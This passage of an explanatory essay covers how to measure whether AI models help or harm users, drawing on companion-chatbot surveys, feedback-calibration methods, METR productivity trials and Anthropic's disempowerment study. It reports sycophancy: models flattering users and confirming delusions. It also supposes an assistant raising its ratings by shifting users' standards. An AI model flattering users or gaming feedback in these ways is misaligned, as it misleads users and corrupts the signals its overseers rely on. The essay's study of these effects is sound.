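Repeating one observation over time can also work. In a hidden Markov model, once we know the user's state on the second of three occasions, the three observations are independent of each other. Allman and colleagues use this to show that three consecutive yes/no observations are enough to determine a two-state model, again with rare exceptions and except for which state is which. Their proof assumes that the share of users in each state has settled at its long-run level, which is unlikely in the months after a launch. It also doesn't apply if the three observations are requests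 about the same bug, because those are related even when we know the user's state.

### Do users differ, or does use change them?

Programmers who asked for finished code last week are more likely to ask for it this week. Heckman's *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981) separates two explanations for this pattern. Under "true state dependence", the experience itself changes what people do later. Under "spurious state dependence", people differ in lasting, unmeasured ways, and their past behaviour only reveals those differences.

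Suppose half of a company's programmers have an 80% chance of asking an AI assistant for finished code in any given week, the other half have a 20% chance, and using the assistant doesn't change these chances. Of those who ask in one week, 68% will ask in the next, compared with 32% of those who don't. Now suppose instead that all the programmers start with a 50% chance of asking, but that asking raises the next week's chance to 68% and not asking lowers it to 32%. Two weeks of records look the same in both cases. The difference matters to anyone considering withholding finished code for a week, because that would reduce later requests only in the second case.

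A third week of records separates these two explanations:

| Week 1 | Week 2 | Ask in week 3 if users differ | Ask in week 3 if use changes users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code | 76% | 68% |
| Alone | Code | 50% | 68% |

If users differ, working alone in week 1 is still evidence about what kind of programmer someone is, whereas only the latest week matters if use changes users in the way described.

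Longer records don't always help. Heckman pictures each person drawing balls from an urn, where a red ball means that the event happens. In one of his versions, everyone starts with the same urn, and drawing a red ball adds more red balls. In a variant of this, everyone starts with one red ball and one black ball, and each draw adds a ball of the colour drawn. The sequence red, red, black then has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12, and black, red, red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, also 1/12. The order of the draws never affects the probability, and the histories have the same distribution as in a population where each person has a fixed chance of drawing red and those chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. No length of record can distinguish that population from the first, in which every draw changes the person's later chances.

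Heckman's version adds balls only after a red draw, so order matters and long records are informative. His basic remedy is to follow the same people over time and allow each person a different baseline. An analyst who assumes one baseline for everyone will mistake lasting differences between people for effects of experience. In his data on married women, having worked before made current employment more likely for those beyond their childbearing years, even after he allowed for differences between women. Methods that did not handle those differences well greatly overstated the effect.

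Comparing each user with their own baseline removes only the differences between users that stay constant. Heckman also found that the unmeasured influences on women's employment drifted over time. A programmer on a stressful project may ask for more code for two months and then stop. During those months, her past requests would predict her next ones even if they had no effect on her. Random assignment deals with both constant and changing differences because it makes the groups alike on average, even in what nobody has measured.

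### Companion chatbots and loneliness

The same two explanations compete in research on people who use chatbots for company. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters such as friends, mentors and romantic partners. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026. Its measure of well-being is the average of six questions, covering life satisfaction, positive and negative feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging. The researchers measured companionship use in three ways:

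| Measure of companionship | How common it was | Coefficient for well-being |
|---|---|---|
| User's stated main purpose | 11.8% of users | −0.48 |
| User's description of the relationship | 51.0% of users | −0.32 |
| Share of sessions in donated chats | 92.9% of 237 donors had at least one | −0.27 |

These coefficients control for intensity of chatbot use, age, gender and relationship status. More intensive use was associated with higher well-being in the two analyses based on survey answers, but not in the one based on donated chats. When the researchers classified people by their stated purpose for using chatbots, the negative association between companionship and well-being was stronger among those who used chatbots more intensively and among those who disclosed more about themselves. Neither result was significant when the researchers classified people by how they described their relationship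 with the chatbot.

People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to give companionship as their main purpose for using a chatbot, which suggests that isolation may come first. But relying on a chatbot may also get people into the habit of turning to it instead of to other people. Zhang and colleagues discuss both possibilities and acknowledge that they can't tell which is right, because their survey measured everything at one time.

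Suppose a survey covers 600 people who use companion chatbots and 600 who don't, and finds that 300 of the users and 100 of the others are lonely. At least three histories lead to that result:

| Effect of the chatbot | Lonely users before | Lonely users now | Lonely non-users, before and now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes people lonelier | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| None | 300 | 300 | 100 |
| Makes people less lonely | 400 | 300 | 100 |

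Even if the chatbot helps, users are three times as likely as non-users to be lonely, because so many lonely people sought it out. A record of how lonely people were before they started using it would distinguish the three rows, as long as their loneliness would have stayed the same without it. Zhang and colleagues had no such record, because they included only people who had already used Character.AI for more than a month, and half had used it for over a year.

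Repeating the survey in other countries doesn't help determine whether chatbots reduce well-being or unhappy people seek them out. Savolainen told PsyPost that social chatbot use was related to poorer mental well-being in all six European countries her team sampled. If unhappy people everywhere seek out chatbots, we would expect that association in every country, whatever the chatbots do to them. A Stanford HAI headline, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), describes the association in causal terms, but the survey does not establish causation.

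Following people over time narrows the possibilities but hasn't settled the question. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries over 12 months. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increases in chatbot use predicted later increases in loneliness. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict feeling less connected. The apparent direction of the relationship depends partly on how loneliness is measured, and they describe their analyses as exploratory.

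Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Intensive use at the start had no significant direct association with well-being a year later (β = −0.03, p = 0.51). The negative result was indirect. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and intensive use at the second survey was associated with lower well-being in that same survey. The researchers adjusted for well-being at the start, but users who became lonelier during the year might have turned to chatbots more as a result. Time spent with other people, which statistically explained most of the association, was also measured in the second survey. The changes over the year could therefore mean that chatbot use lowered well-being or that falling well-being increased chatbot use.

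An experiment avoids the problem that people who seek out a chatbot may differ from those who don't. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes one that followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks. In that experiment, talking to a chatbot could leave people feeling lonelier.

### Users who leave or stay silent

Suppose an assistant makes 600 of its 1,000 users better off by one unit each and 400 worse off by one unit each. The average effect is 0.2. If 300 of the harmed users then leave, the average among the remaining 700 is (600 − 100)/700, or 0.71. If they leave a hundred at a time, the company will see the average rise from 0.2 to 0.33, then to 0.5 and 0.71, even though no user has become better off during that time.

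The company would see the same 0.71 if the 300 people who left had all benefited, perhaps because they were programmers who had learned to work alone, and the average for the original 1,000 would then be 0.8. The remaining users' records and the count of departures fit both conclusions. To decide between them, the company could contact a random sample of the people who left. If it contacted 60, all of them replied, and 15 had gained while 45 had lost, it would estimate an average effect of about −0.5 for those who left and about 0.35 for everyone.

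People also drop out of the data when they stop answering surveys. In the year-long study of Character.AI users, 63% of participants did not complete the second survey. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 979 of Folk and Dunn's 2,149 participants completed all four surveys. As with the heart patients' skipped surveys, the remaining answers may come disproportionately from people who are doing well.

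Missing data can also bias results in the other direction. In the earlier Character.AI study, people could donate their chat histories for an extra $20. According to the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, users with lower well-being were more likely to donate, as were those who disclosed more about themselves to chatbots. A researcher who assumed that unhappy people were less likely to share their chats would have corrected the data in the wrong direction. The supplement's text and regression table are inconsistent about whether heavier users were more likely or less likely to donate.

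### When the assistant changes the answers

So far, a report of benefit has counted as benefit. Over a year, though, an assistant can change both how well a user is doing and the standard by which she judges it. Suppose a programmer rates how well she copes with her work on a scale from 0 to 10:

```
change in rating = change in coping − change in standard
```

If a programmer's rating of how well she is coping rises from 6 to 7, she may be coping one point better and judging herself by the same standard. Or she may be coping no better, but have come to think that a programmer who can't start a task without an assistant is doing fine. Her rating can also fall while she improves. If learning makes her two points better but raises her standard by three, because she now notices mistakes she used to miss, she will rate herself one point lower. Even monthly ratings from a million users couldn't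 separate changes in how well people cope from changes in the standards they judge themselves by.

If the welfare standard is skill, testing the user without the assistant avoids the problem. If the standard is how she judges her own life, there is no equivalent test, but she could rate the same description of an imaginary programmer in January and again in December. If she rates the programmer one point higher in December, her standard has probably fallen by one point, and the analyst can subtract that point from the change in her rating of her own life. This works only if she judges herself and other people by the same standard.

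Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because the assistant may shift standards only in the group that uses it. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on their social health. But within the chatbot group, people who saw the chatbot as more human reported that it had affected their relationships more. It may have affected those people more, even if the overall effect was too small to detect, or seeing it as human may have led them to credit it with more influence.

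The distinction matters more if a company trains the assistant on such reports, because the assistant could then raise its score just as effectively by changing users' standards as by improving their lives.

### Ranges in place of a single number

When the data can't determine a single answer, a researcher can report every answer that fits them. Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, shows how to do this for missing answers. Suppose 30% of users answer a survey, and 80% of those report that they benefited. Taking their reports as accurate, the share of all users who benefited is:

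```
0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × (share of silent users who benefited)
```

The share of silent users who benefited could be anything from 0% to 100%, so between 24% and 94% of all users benefited. The range is 70 percentage points wide because 70% of users didn't respond. Sending the survey to ten times as many people wouldn't narrow it if the response rate stayed the same.

Manski's example comes from a study of homeless people in Minneapolis. Interviewers spoke to 106 men but could find only 64 of them six months later, of whom 21 had a home. The share with a home was 33% among the men they found, but it could have been anything from 20% to 59% among all 106.

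The same calculation applies to the year-long study of Character.AI users. Of the 439 people who answered the second survey, 331 (75%) were still using chatbots. Among the original 1,182, the share could be anywhere from 28% to 91%.

Assumptions about the silent users narrow the range. In the survey with a 30% response rate, they have these effects:

| Assumption about silent users | Share of all users who benefited |
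|---|---|
| None | 24% to 94% |
| They benefited no more often than those who answered | 24% to 80% |
| Their rate is within 20 points of the rate among those who answered | 66% to 94% |
| Both of the above | 66% to 80% |
| They benefited exactly as often as those who answered | 80% |

Reporting only the 80% relies on the assumption in the last row, which the survey cannot test. Showing the whole table lets readers stop at the strongest assumption they find believable. Someone who thinks satisfied users are more likely to answer might accept the second row, but the Character.AI donors are a reason for caution because the less happy users there contributed more.

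The company can also narrow the range by changing how it collects answers. Suppose it sends a random half of its users a different invitation to the same survey, one that offers to fix any problems. In that half, 50% answer and 40% of those report benefit, so between 20% and 70% of that half benefited. Because the split is random, the true share should be the same in both halves, so it must lie in both ranges, which leaves 24% to 70%. This again relies on the exclusion restriction, here the assumption that the invitation affects who answers but not whether people benefited or how they describe it. If the two ranges had not overlapped, the company would have known that the assumption was false.

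Mistaken reports widen the range. In the original survey, if up to a quarter of the people who reported a benefit did not benefit, and up to a quarter of those who reported no benefit did benefit, then between 18% and 95.5% of all users benefited.

Even complete and accurate answers would leave a range of possible values for the assistant's effect, because nobody observes how the same person would have done with the alternative. Suppose half of a company's programmers choose a tutoring mode and 70% of them pass an unaided test, compared with 40% of the other half. If everyone had used tutoring, between 35% and 85% would have passed, depending on how the people who didn't choose it would have done with it. If nobody had used it, between 20% and 70% would have passed. The effect of tutoring on the pass rate is therefore between −35 and +65 percentage points.

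Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, explains that such a range always includes zero unless the researcher adds assumptions, so the data alone can't show whether an effect is good or bad. One common assumption is that the treatment never makes anyone's outcome worse, which would narrow the range here to 0 to +65 points. That may be reasonable for a tutoring mode, but for a companion chatbot it would rule out in advance the harm that researchers are trying to detect.

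## Using a trusted user report to calibrate other signals

A company can also narrow the range if it trusts one kind of report. Suppose users of an assistant seldom complain, and almost never complain about an answer they valued. The company can check which other behaviours tend to go with complaints, then use those behaviours to interpret the many conversations without complaints. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) develop this method for recommendation systems and call the trusted report an anchor.

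### From complaint rates to value

Applied to an assistant, the method uses these yes/no quantities:

- V is the hidden value: whether the user valued an answer.
- A is the anchor: whether she complained about it.
- B is the rest of her recorded behaviour, such as whether she copied the code, asked a follow-up question or came back the next day.

The aim is to find P(V | A, B), the probability that she valued the answer given everything in the record. Take all the answers with the same pattern of behaviour, for instance those where the user copied the code and asked nothing more. Some of these users valued the answer and others didn't, so their complaint rate c is a mixture:

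```
c = s × v + (1 − s) × u
s = (u − c) / (u − v)
```

Here s is the share of these answers that users valued, v is the complaint rate for valued answers, and u is the complaint rate for unvalued ones. If complaints follow 1% of valued answers and 11% of unvalued ones, a pattern with a 5% complaint rate implies that users valued 60% of the answers. The probability that a particular user valued her answer is then 12% if she complained and 62.5% if she didn't.

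Milli and colleagues get this result by inverting a matrix:

```
( c     )   ( v       u     )   ( s     )
( 1 − c ) = ( 1 − v   1 − u ) × ( 1 − s )
```

The matrix can be inverted if its determinant, v − u, is not zero. But inverting it involves dividing by v − u, which magnifies errors when that difference is small. Suppose the 11% came from a test group that the company had reminded to give feedback, and ordinary users complain about only 6% of unvalued answers. The same 5% complaint rate would then imply that users valued 20% of the answers, not 60%.

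The company would probably miss that mistake, because every pattern would still give a believable share. The reverse mistake is easier to catch. If the company assumed 6% when the true figure was 11%, a pattern with a 10% complaint rate would imply that users valued −80% of the answers.

The method relies on three assumptions about the anchor:

- **Complaints respond to value.** Whatever else a user did, her chance of complaining must depend on whether she valued the answer. Otherwise u equals v and the formula divides by zero.
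- **Complaints influence no other recorded behaviour.** On many platforms a complaint is the last thing a user does with an item. In a chat, typing "this is wrong" breaks the assumption, because it changes the next answer and what she does with it. A button whose presses never reach the assistant comes closer to satisfying it.
- **A complaint means the same thing whatever else led to it.** People may be more likely to complain after running the code. Among those who complain, the share who valued the answer must still be the same whether or not they ran it.

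The company also has to supply v and u, since its records don't show which answers users valued. If only value affects whether people complain, it can calculate both rates from the overall complaint rate and two further assumptions. Say 60 out of 1,000 answers draw a complaint. The company assumes that users valued half of all answers and that 5 of the 60 complaints were about valued ones. Subtraction gives the rest:

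| | Valued | Not valued | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 5 | 55 | 60 |
| No complaint | 495 | 445 | 940 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Complaints therefore follow 1% of valued answers and 11% of unvalued ones. If running the code also affects complaints, the company needs separate tables for people who ran it and people who didn't. To fill them in, it must know how often people run code they value and code they don't. It must also specify which behaviours affect which others.

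The assumed overall share of valued items matters much more for estimating welfare than for ranking items. Milli and colleagues set it at 50% and argue that the choice matters little, because they want a score for ranking. If the company assumed 80% in the example above, v would be about 0.6% and u 27.5%, and the company would estimate that users valued 84% of the answers in the pattern with a 5% complaint rate. The ranking of patterns would stay the same. But the estimate averaged over all patterns always equals the share the company assumed, so the company can't use the method to learn whether users value most of the assistant's answers.

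### Twitter's "See less often" button

Milli and colleagues tested the method on Twitter notifications chosen by an algorithm, such as one announcing that somebody had tweeted after a long silence. Users could open a notification from their phone's home screen or click on it inside the app, then reply to the tweet, share it or mark it as a favourite. They could also press "See less often". The researchers used this button as the anchor, assuming that nobody pressed it for a notification they valued. They fitted the model to three days of data.

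Milli and colleagues also needed to know how often people click on notifications they value and on those they don't. They compared notifications sent at random with notifications the algorithm had chosen, assuming that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. For example, if people clicked on 10% of random notifications and 25% of chosen ones, they must have clicked on 40% of those they valued. They call this a heuristic and warn that an algorithm optimised for clicks may attract more clicks for reasons other than value. Optimising for the estimated value would then partly reward engagement, which the estimate was meant to replace.

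The results depended heavily on which behaviours the model allowed to affect each other. This table gives the estimated probability that a user valued a notification, given one behaviour and ignoring the rest:

| Behaviour | All behaviours independent given value | Opening or clicking does not affect "See less often" | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opted out of notifications | −99.74 | −0.93 | −0.07 |
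| Clicked in the app | −1.19 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Opened from the home screen | −0.37 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Watched a video | −0.48 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Followed a link | −0.30 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Replied | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Marked as a favourite | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Retweeted | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Stayed over 20 seconds | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Quoted in a new tweet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The negative probabilities in the first model show that its independence assumption was badly wrong. In the middle column, most behaviours have probabilities below the starting 0.5, so clicking appears to be evidence against value. Milli and colleagues found that people were more likely to press "See less often" after clicking or opening a tweet, probably because they wanted to see it before judging it. With this effect included in the model, every behaviour except opting out became evidence of value.

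The full model also distinguishes between combinations of behaviour. Given a long stretch of activity on Twitter, the probability is 0.91 if the user opened the notification from her home screen, but 0.64 if she clicked on it inside the app, where she was already active.

Milli and colleagues judged the model by whether such relationships made sense. They chose not to report engagement figures because they wanted to measure something else. Their check is weaker than an independent test because they had already revised the model after seeing implausible results. Some of the final numbers also look too high, given that, as they acknowledge, people reply in anger and mark tweets as favourites to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

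*Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a widely used handbook, calls this kind of check evidence from internal structure and describes four other kinds of evidence. Milli and colleagues discuss ways to collect the other four but did not test them. For example, a platform could ask people why they press the button, or check whether the estimates predict survey answers about what people value. It could also track whether more users complain or leave once it optimises for the estimate.

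A model that passed all these checks would still measure only the kind of value its anchor reflects. For example, a programmer who wants finished code every morning would never press "See less often" on that code, however little she was learning.

### Splitting value into parts

A single yes/no value can't distinguish a video that someone watched to the end without much interest from one she loved. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits hidden value into three parts for YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos. The parts represent how much of a video the user watches, how actively she responds, and whether her response is positive or negative. If two people finish a video and one presses "like" while the other presses "dislike", they differ mainly in the third part.

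Their factorised latent value model predicts signals such as watch time, likes, dislikes and survey answers. The prediction for each yes/no signal has this form:

```
log-odds of signal = baseline + gain × hidden value
```

The baseline depends only on the length of the video, the user's habits and the current session. If a video has a hidden value of 1 to two users and the gain is 1, the model predicts a 73% chance of a like from the one who likes half of all videos and a 2.7% chance from the one who likes 1%. A like from someone who rarely gives them is therefore much stronger evidence that the video was unusually good for her.

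Chang and colleagues train the baseline separately, so the hidden value has to explain only what the baseline can't. They also use only the consumption part of the hidden value to predict watch time, and only the other two parts together to predict explicit feedback. Dislikes and satisfaction surveys determine which end of the third part's scale is positive, much as an anchor would, but they don't determine what share of videos people valued.

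Compared with YouTube's existing model, the new one predicted likes and dislikes better and reduced the typical error in predicted watch time from 24.47 to 23.35. It was slightly worse at predicting whether people would finish a video, mainly because of videos under a minute long. Chang and colleagues argue that the old model had exploited people's tendency to finish short videos more often. In a 14-day randomised test, the new model raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%.

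An assistant could use a similar baseline to adjust for the length of its answers and for users who thank it no matter what it writes. But over a year, subtracting a user's habits could also remove the long-term effect that matters. If a programmer has become dependent on the assistant because of how it behaves, her daily requests and thumbs-up become part of her baseline, and the hidden value shows only whether today's answer was better than usual. Chang and colleagues state that "value" in their paper does not mean long-term value to the user.

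### Flattering answers get better ratings

The nearest equivalent of "See less often" on most assistants is the thumbs-down, but people may press it for answers that are good for them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery, by comparing 11 AI models with people. On average, the models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the user in 51% of disputes taken from a Reddit forum whose members had decided against the user every time.

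Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a critical chatbot.

| Measure | Flattering compared with critical |
|---|---|
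| Rated quality of the response | 9–15% higher |
| Intention to return | 13% higher |
| Trust in the AI's ability | 6–8% higher |
| Trust in its integrity | 6–9% higher |
| Belief that they had been right | 25–62% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 10–28% lower |

People who had received criticism were also more likely to apologise or admit fault in their letters to the other person in the dispute (75%, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery).

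These results are a serious problem for using a rating as an anchor, because the answers that people rated higher also made them less willing to repair their relationships. However, the study doesn't show that flattery made anyone's life worse, because it measured intentions and letters right after one interaction, and some participants in the live chats may have been in the right. It also had no neutral condition, so the differences could come partly from people's dislike of criticism.

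A calibration that was once right could become wrong if the assistant becomes more flattering. Suppose the company whose users value 60% of answers releases an update that makes its assistant more flattering but no more useful. The share of unvalued answers that draw complaints falls from 11% to 6%, so the overall complaint rate falls from 5% to 3%. If the company still uses 11% in its formula, it will conclude that users now value 80% of answers.

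### Perceived and measured speed

Even without flattery, people can misjudge how much an assistant helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran in early 2025 with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each of 246 tasks whether the developer could use AI.

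| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecasts before the tasks | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimates after the study | 20% shorter |
| Comparison of times with and without AI | 19% longer |

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers thought using it had cut the time to 80 minutes, but the trial's estimate was 119 minutes. The times in the last row also came from the developers, who reported how long they had worked on each task. They had experienced that time directly, but to judge the effect of AI they had to imagine doing the same task without it.

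A larger experiment that METR (2026) started in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, did not reproduce the slowdown. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI among developers from the original trial and 4% less among new recruits, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. Self-reported times also became less reliable, because developers worked on other things while AI agents ran.

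METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on how much AI is speeding up research across the company. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and attributes most of the acceleration to AI.

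Developers may still misjudge how much AI helps them. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported a median threefold increase in speed and a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. METR looked closely at seven people who gave especially high estimates of value, and concluded that the two whose work it could see publicly had both overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may also be unrepresentative. METR knew of no study other than the 2025 trial that compared developers' own estimates with experimental results for the same people.

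Even an accurate report of time saved can overstate the benefit. Suppose a programmer uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour instead of ten, but without AI she would have skipped it and lost very little. METR (2026) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, the gain in value is at least the speed-up on the tasks people did before AI and at most the speed-up on the tasks they do now.

### Thumbs, later questions and validated scales

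Thumbs ratings are easy to collect, but few users give them. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google. The developers rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, which the paper attributes to a reluctance to interrupt their work. Users who do rate may also be unusual. About three-quarters of ratings in a sample from Claude in late 2024 were positive, but *Who's in Charge?* (2026) cautions that they come from a self-selected group.

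Users may also rate generously. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), users' direct ratings were higher than their interview answers suggested, and the two measures were only weakly correlated.

Asking users again later gives them time to find out how the assistant's help turned out. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) collected both immediate and follow-up ratings for 71 of 182 conversations, on average 44 hours apart. Trust was the only measure that changed significantly, and most of the changes were downward (p = 0.045). Some people revised their ratings after running the code or trying an idea. A delay of about two days may be long enough for users to discover a bug but too short for them to notice slower effects, such as losing a skill.

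How long to wait before asking users for a report depends on when the consequences appear. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) asked people immediately after a chat how prepared they felt for a doctor's appointment. Two weeks later, it asked those who had seen a doctor how well the visit had matched the expectations they had discussed with the AI. The first answer is available sooner, but only the second can reflect what happened at the appointment.

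For slower changes, *PAUSE* (2026), a self-reflection tool, asks people to compare their habits now with those before they regularly used AI. Its questions cover checking facts, coming up with ideas, reading original sources in full and writing personal messages unaided. This helps distinguish someone who has stopped doing these things from someone who never did them. But people have to remember what they did a year or more ago, and *PAUSE* describes such reports as noisy and biased.

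A validated scale is a questionnaire that researchers have tested to confirm it measures what it should. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery also raised scores on a validated trust questionnaire. The questionnaire had been validated as a measure of trust, not of whether the AI deserved trust or whether trusting it was good for people. A scale for life satisfaction or depression is closer to welfare, but without a comparison group, a change in its score is weak evidence about an assistant, as in the Ash studies.

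| | Thumbs | Later question | Validated welfare scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | During or just after a conversation | Once consequences are visible | At set intervals, often about recent weeks or life overall |
| Example of response | 0.6% of turns in Google's assistant | Both ratings for 39% of conversations in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* | 0.3% of Ash users at the start and after three weeks |
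| Standard it mostly reflects | Felt experience or immediate desire | Informed preference if about regret, skill if about unaided work | Felt experience or judgement of life overall, depending on the scale |

The response rates come from very different groups, so they don't show that people generally prefer later questions. Study participants have a reason to answer that ordinary users don't have.

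Reports that users give at the same moment can reflect different standards of welfare. amandango's *AI Wellbeing Dashboard* proposes asking people after each interaction how it made them feel, whether it left them more able to make their own choices, and whether they achieved what they wanted. It treats short-term reports as a compromise, because following people for years would be better but much harder.

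A company can use a small number of later reports to calibrate signals it collects more often, such as complaints. It might randomly select 1,000 answers and pay the users to say three months later whether each answer was worth having. Suppose they say yes for 600, of which 6 had drawn complaints at the time, and no for 400, of which 44 had. The complaint rate is then 1% for valued answers and 11% for the others. The company no longer has to guess these rates or the overall share of valued answers.

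Even with 1,000 replies, the estimates are uncertain. The 95% interval for the 11% figure is roughly 8% to 14%, so with a 5% complaint rate, users may have valued anywhere from 43% to 69% of the answers. If some people don't reply, the range widens.

### When the assistant affects the later report

Asking users later doesn't remove the assistant's influence from their reports. If an assistant persuaded a user that she was right in a quarrel with a friend, she may feel no regret a month later, even if the friendship has ended, because she blames the friend.

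Regret can also depend on things other than results. *Guidance Source Matters* (2025) asked people doing a data-analysis task how much they regretted relying on guidance, on a scale from 1 to 7. The median was 5.0 when the guidance was labeled as coming from an AI, 3.5 when it had no label, and 2.0 when it was labeled as coming from an expert or a group of analysts. People who became more confident because of the guidance reported less regret. An assistant that makes users more confident might therefore reduce their regret without improving their results, which would also be a problem for training on hindsight feedback.

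Calibration can't detect an assistant's influence on user reports if it changes both the early and the later reports. Suppose the assistant benefits 600 of 1,000 users and persuades 200 of the other 400 that it helped them too. Those 200 neither complain at the time nor express regret three months later. In the later survey, 80% of users report that they benefited, although only 60% did, and the lack of complaints from the 200 seems to confirm the survey result.

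Questions about events are less vulnerable to misjudgment than questions about benefit, because the user doesn't have to judge whether the assistant helped her. She can report whether she and her friend have spoken since the quarrel, or whether she finished her work during last week's outage.

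## Judging user welfare from conversation transcripts

Few users answer follow-up questions, but every conversation leaves a transcript, and a language model can read millions of them. Transcripts sometimes include events that ratings and visit counts miss, such as a user coming back to say that the message the assistant drafted has ended a friendship. Researchers usually turn transcripts into a measurement in four steps:

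1. They write a definition of what they are looking for, with examples at each level of severity.
2. They give a language model the definition and a conversation, and ask it for a rating.
3. They compare a sample of its ratings with a person's.
4. They add up the ratings and publish only totals and summaries of large groups, so that nobody has to read private chats.

*Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, applied these steps to 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025.

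### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

In the study, a user counts as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are false, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions conflict with her values. For example, a user might be deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead her to believe that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into putting economic needs ahead of protecting it. Or she might submit a public comment that the assistant wrote for her and that doesn't reflect her position.

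Transcripts seldom show a person's values, so the researchers mainly rated each conversation's potential to lead to disempowerment. They counted harm as "actualised" only when the user wrote something indicating it, such as regret over a message she had sent.

Claude Haiku 4.5 first screened out conversations that had little to do with the question, mostly technical ones, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 rated these from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. It also described the behaviour it found, and a privacy-preserving tool called Clio grouped similar descriptions for a model to summarise. The table combines the paper's figures for actualised harm with rates from a summary by Anthropic:

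| Distortion | Example of a severe case | Moderate | Severe | Actualised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | User relies on Claude for all moral judgements | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | User hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Claude distorted users' beliefs mostly by agreeing with what they already thought, and seldom by inventing facts. In one group of severe cases, it told users that coincidences and technical glitches proved they were under surveillance. Most of these users had asked for confirmation and then built on it.

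Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health or society. The rate was below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations.

The low rate for software depends partly on what the researchers set out to measure. They count losing a skill as disempowering only if the person needs it to perceive the world accurately or to judge and act by her own values. For example, they don't consider someone with GPS disempowered by losing the ability to navigate by the stars. Their screening instructions also exclude purely technical work, including writing and debugging code, so the junior programmer's morning requests would probably never reach Opus. Asking for finished code may well conflict with her aim of working alone, but a single request doesn't show that aim.

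### Agreement with a human reader

To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus matched 74% of these 350 labels exactly and was within one level on 96%. The researchers included many conversations that an earlier classifier had rated severe, because a random sample of 50 would probably have contained none. The check therefore shows that Opus can roughly distinguish the levels, but not how often it flags a harmless conversation.

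Being within one level is also a weak standard for severe cases. In a million conversations, Opus would rate about 8,850 as having moderate potential for distorted actions and 167 as having severe potential. If 88 of the conversations rated severe were really moderate, those errors would equal just 1% of the number rated moderate but make up more than half of those rated severe. The check would count all 88 as within one level.

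In a test on 5,000 conversations, the screening step also discarded about 12% of those in which the full classifiers found moderate or severe potential.

### When the harm is rare

Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of harmful conversations but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 conversations, it produces these results:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
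|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

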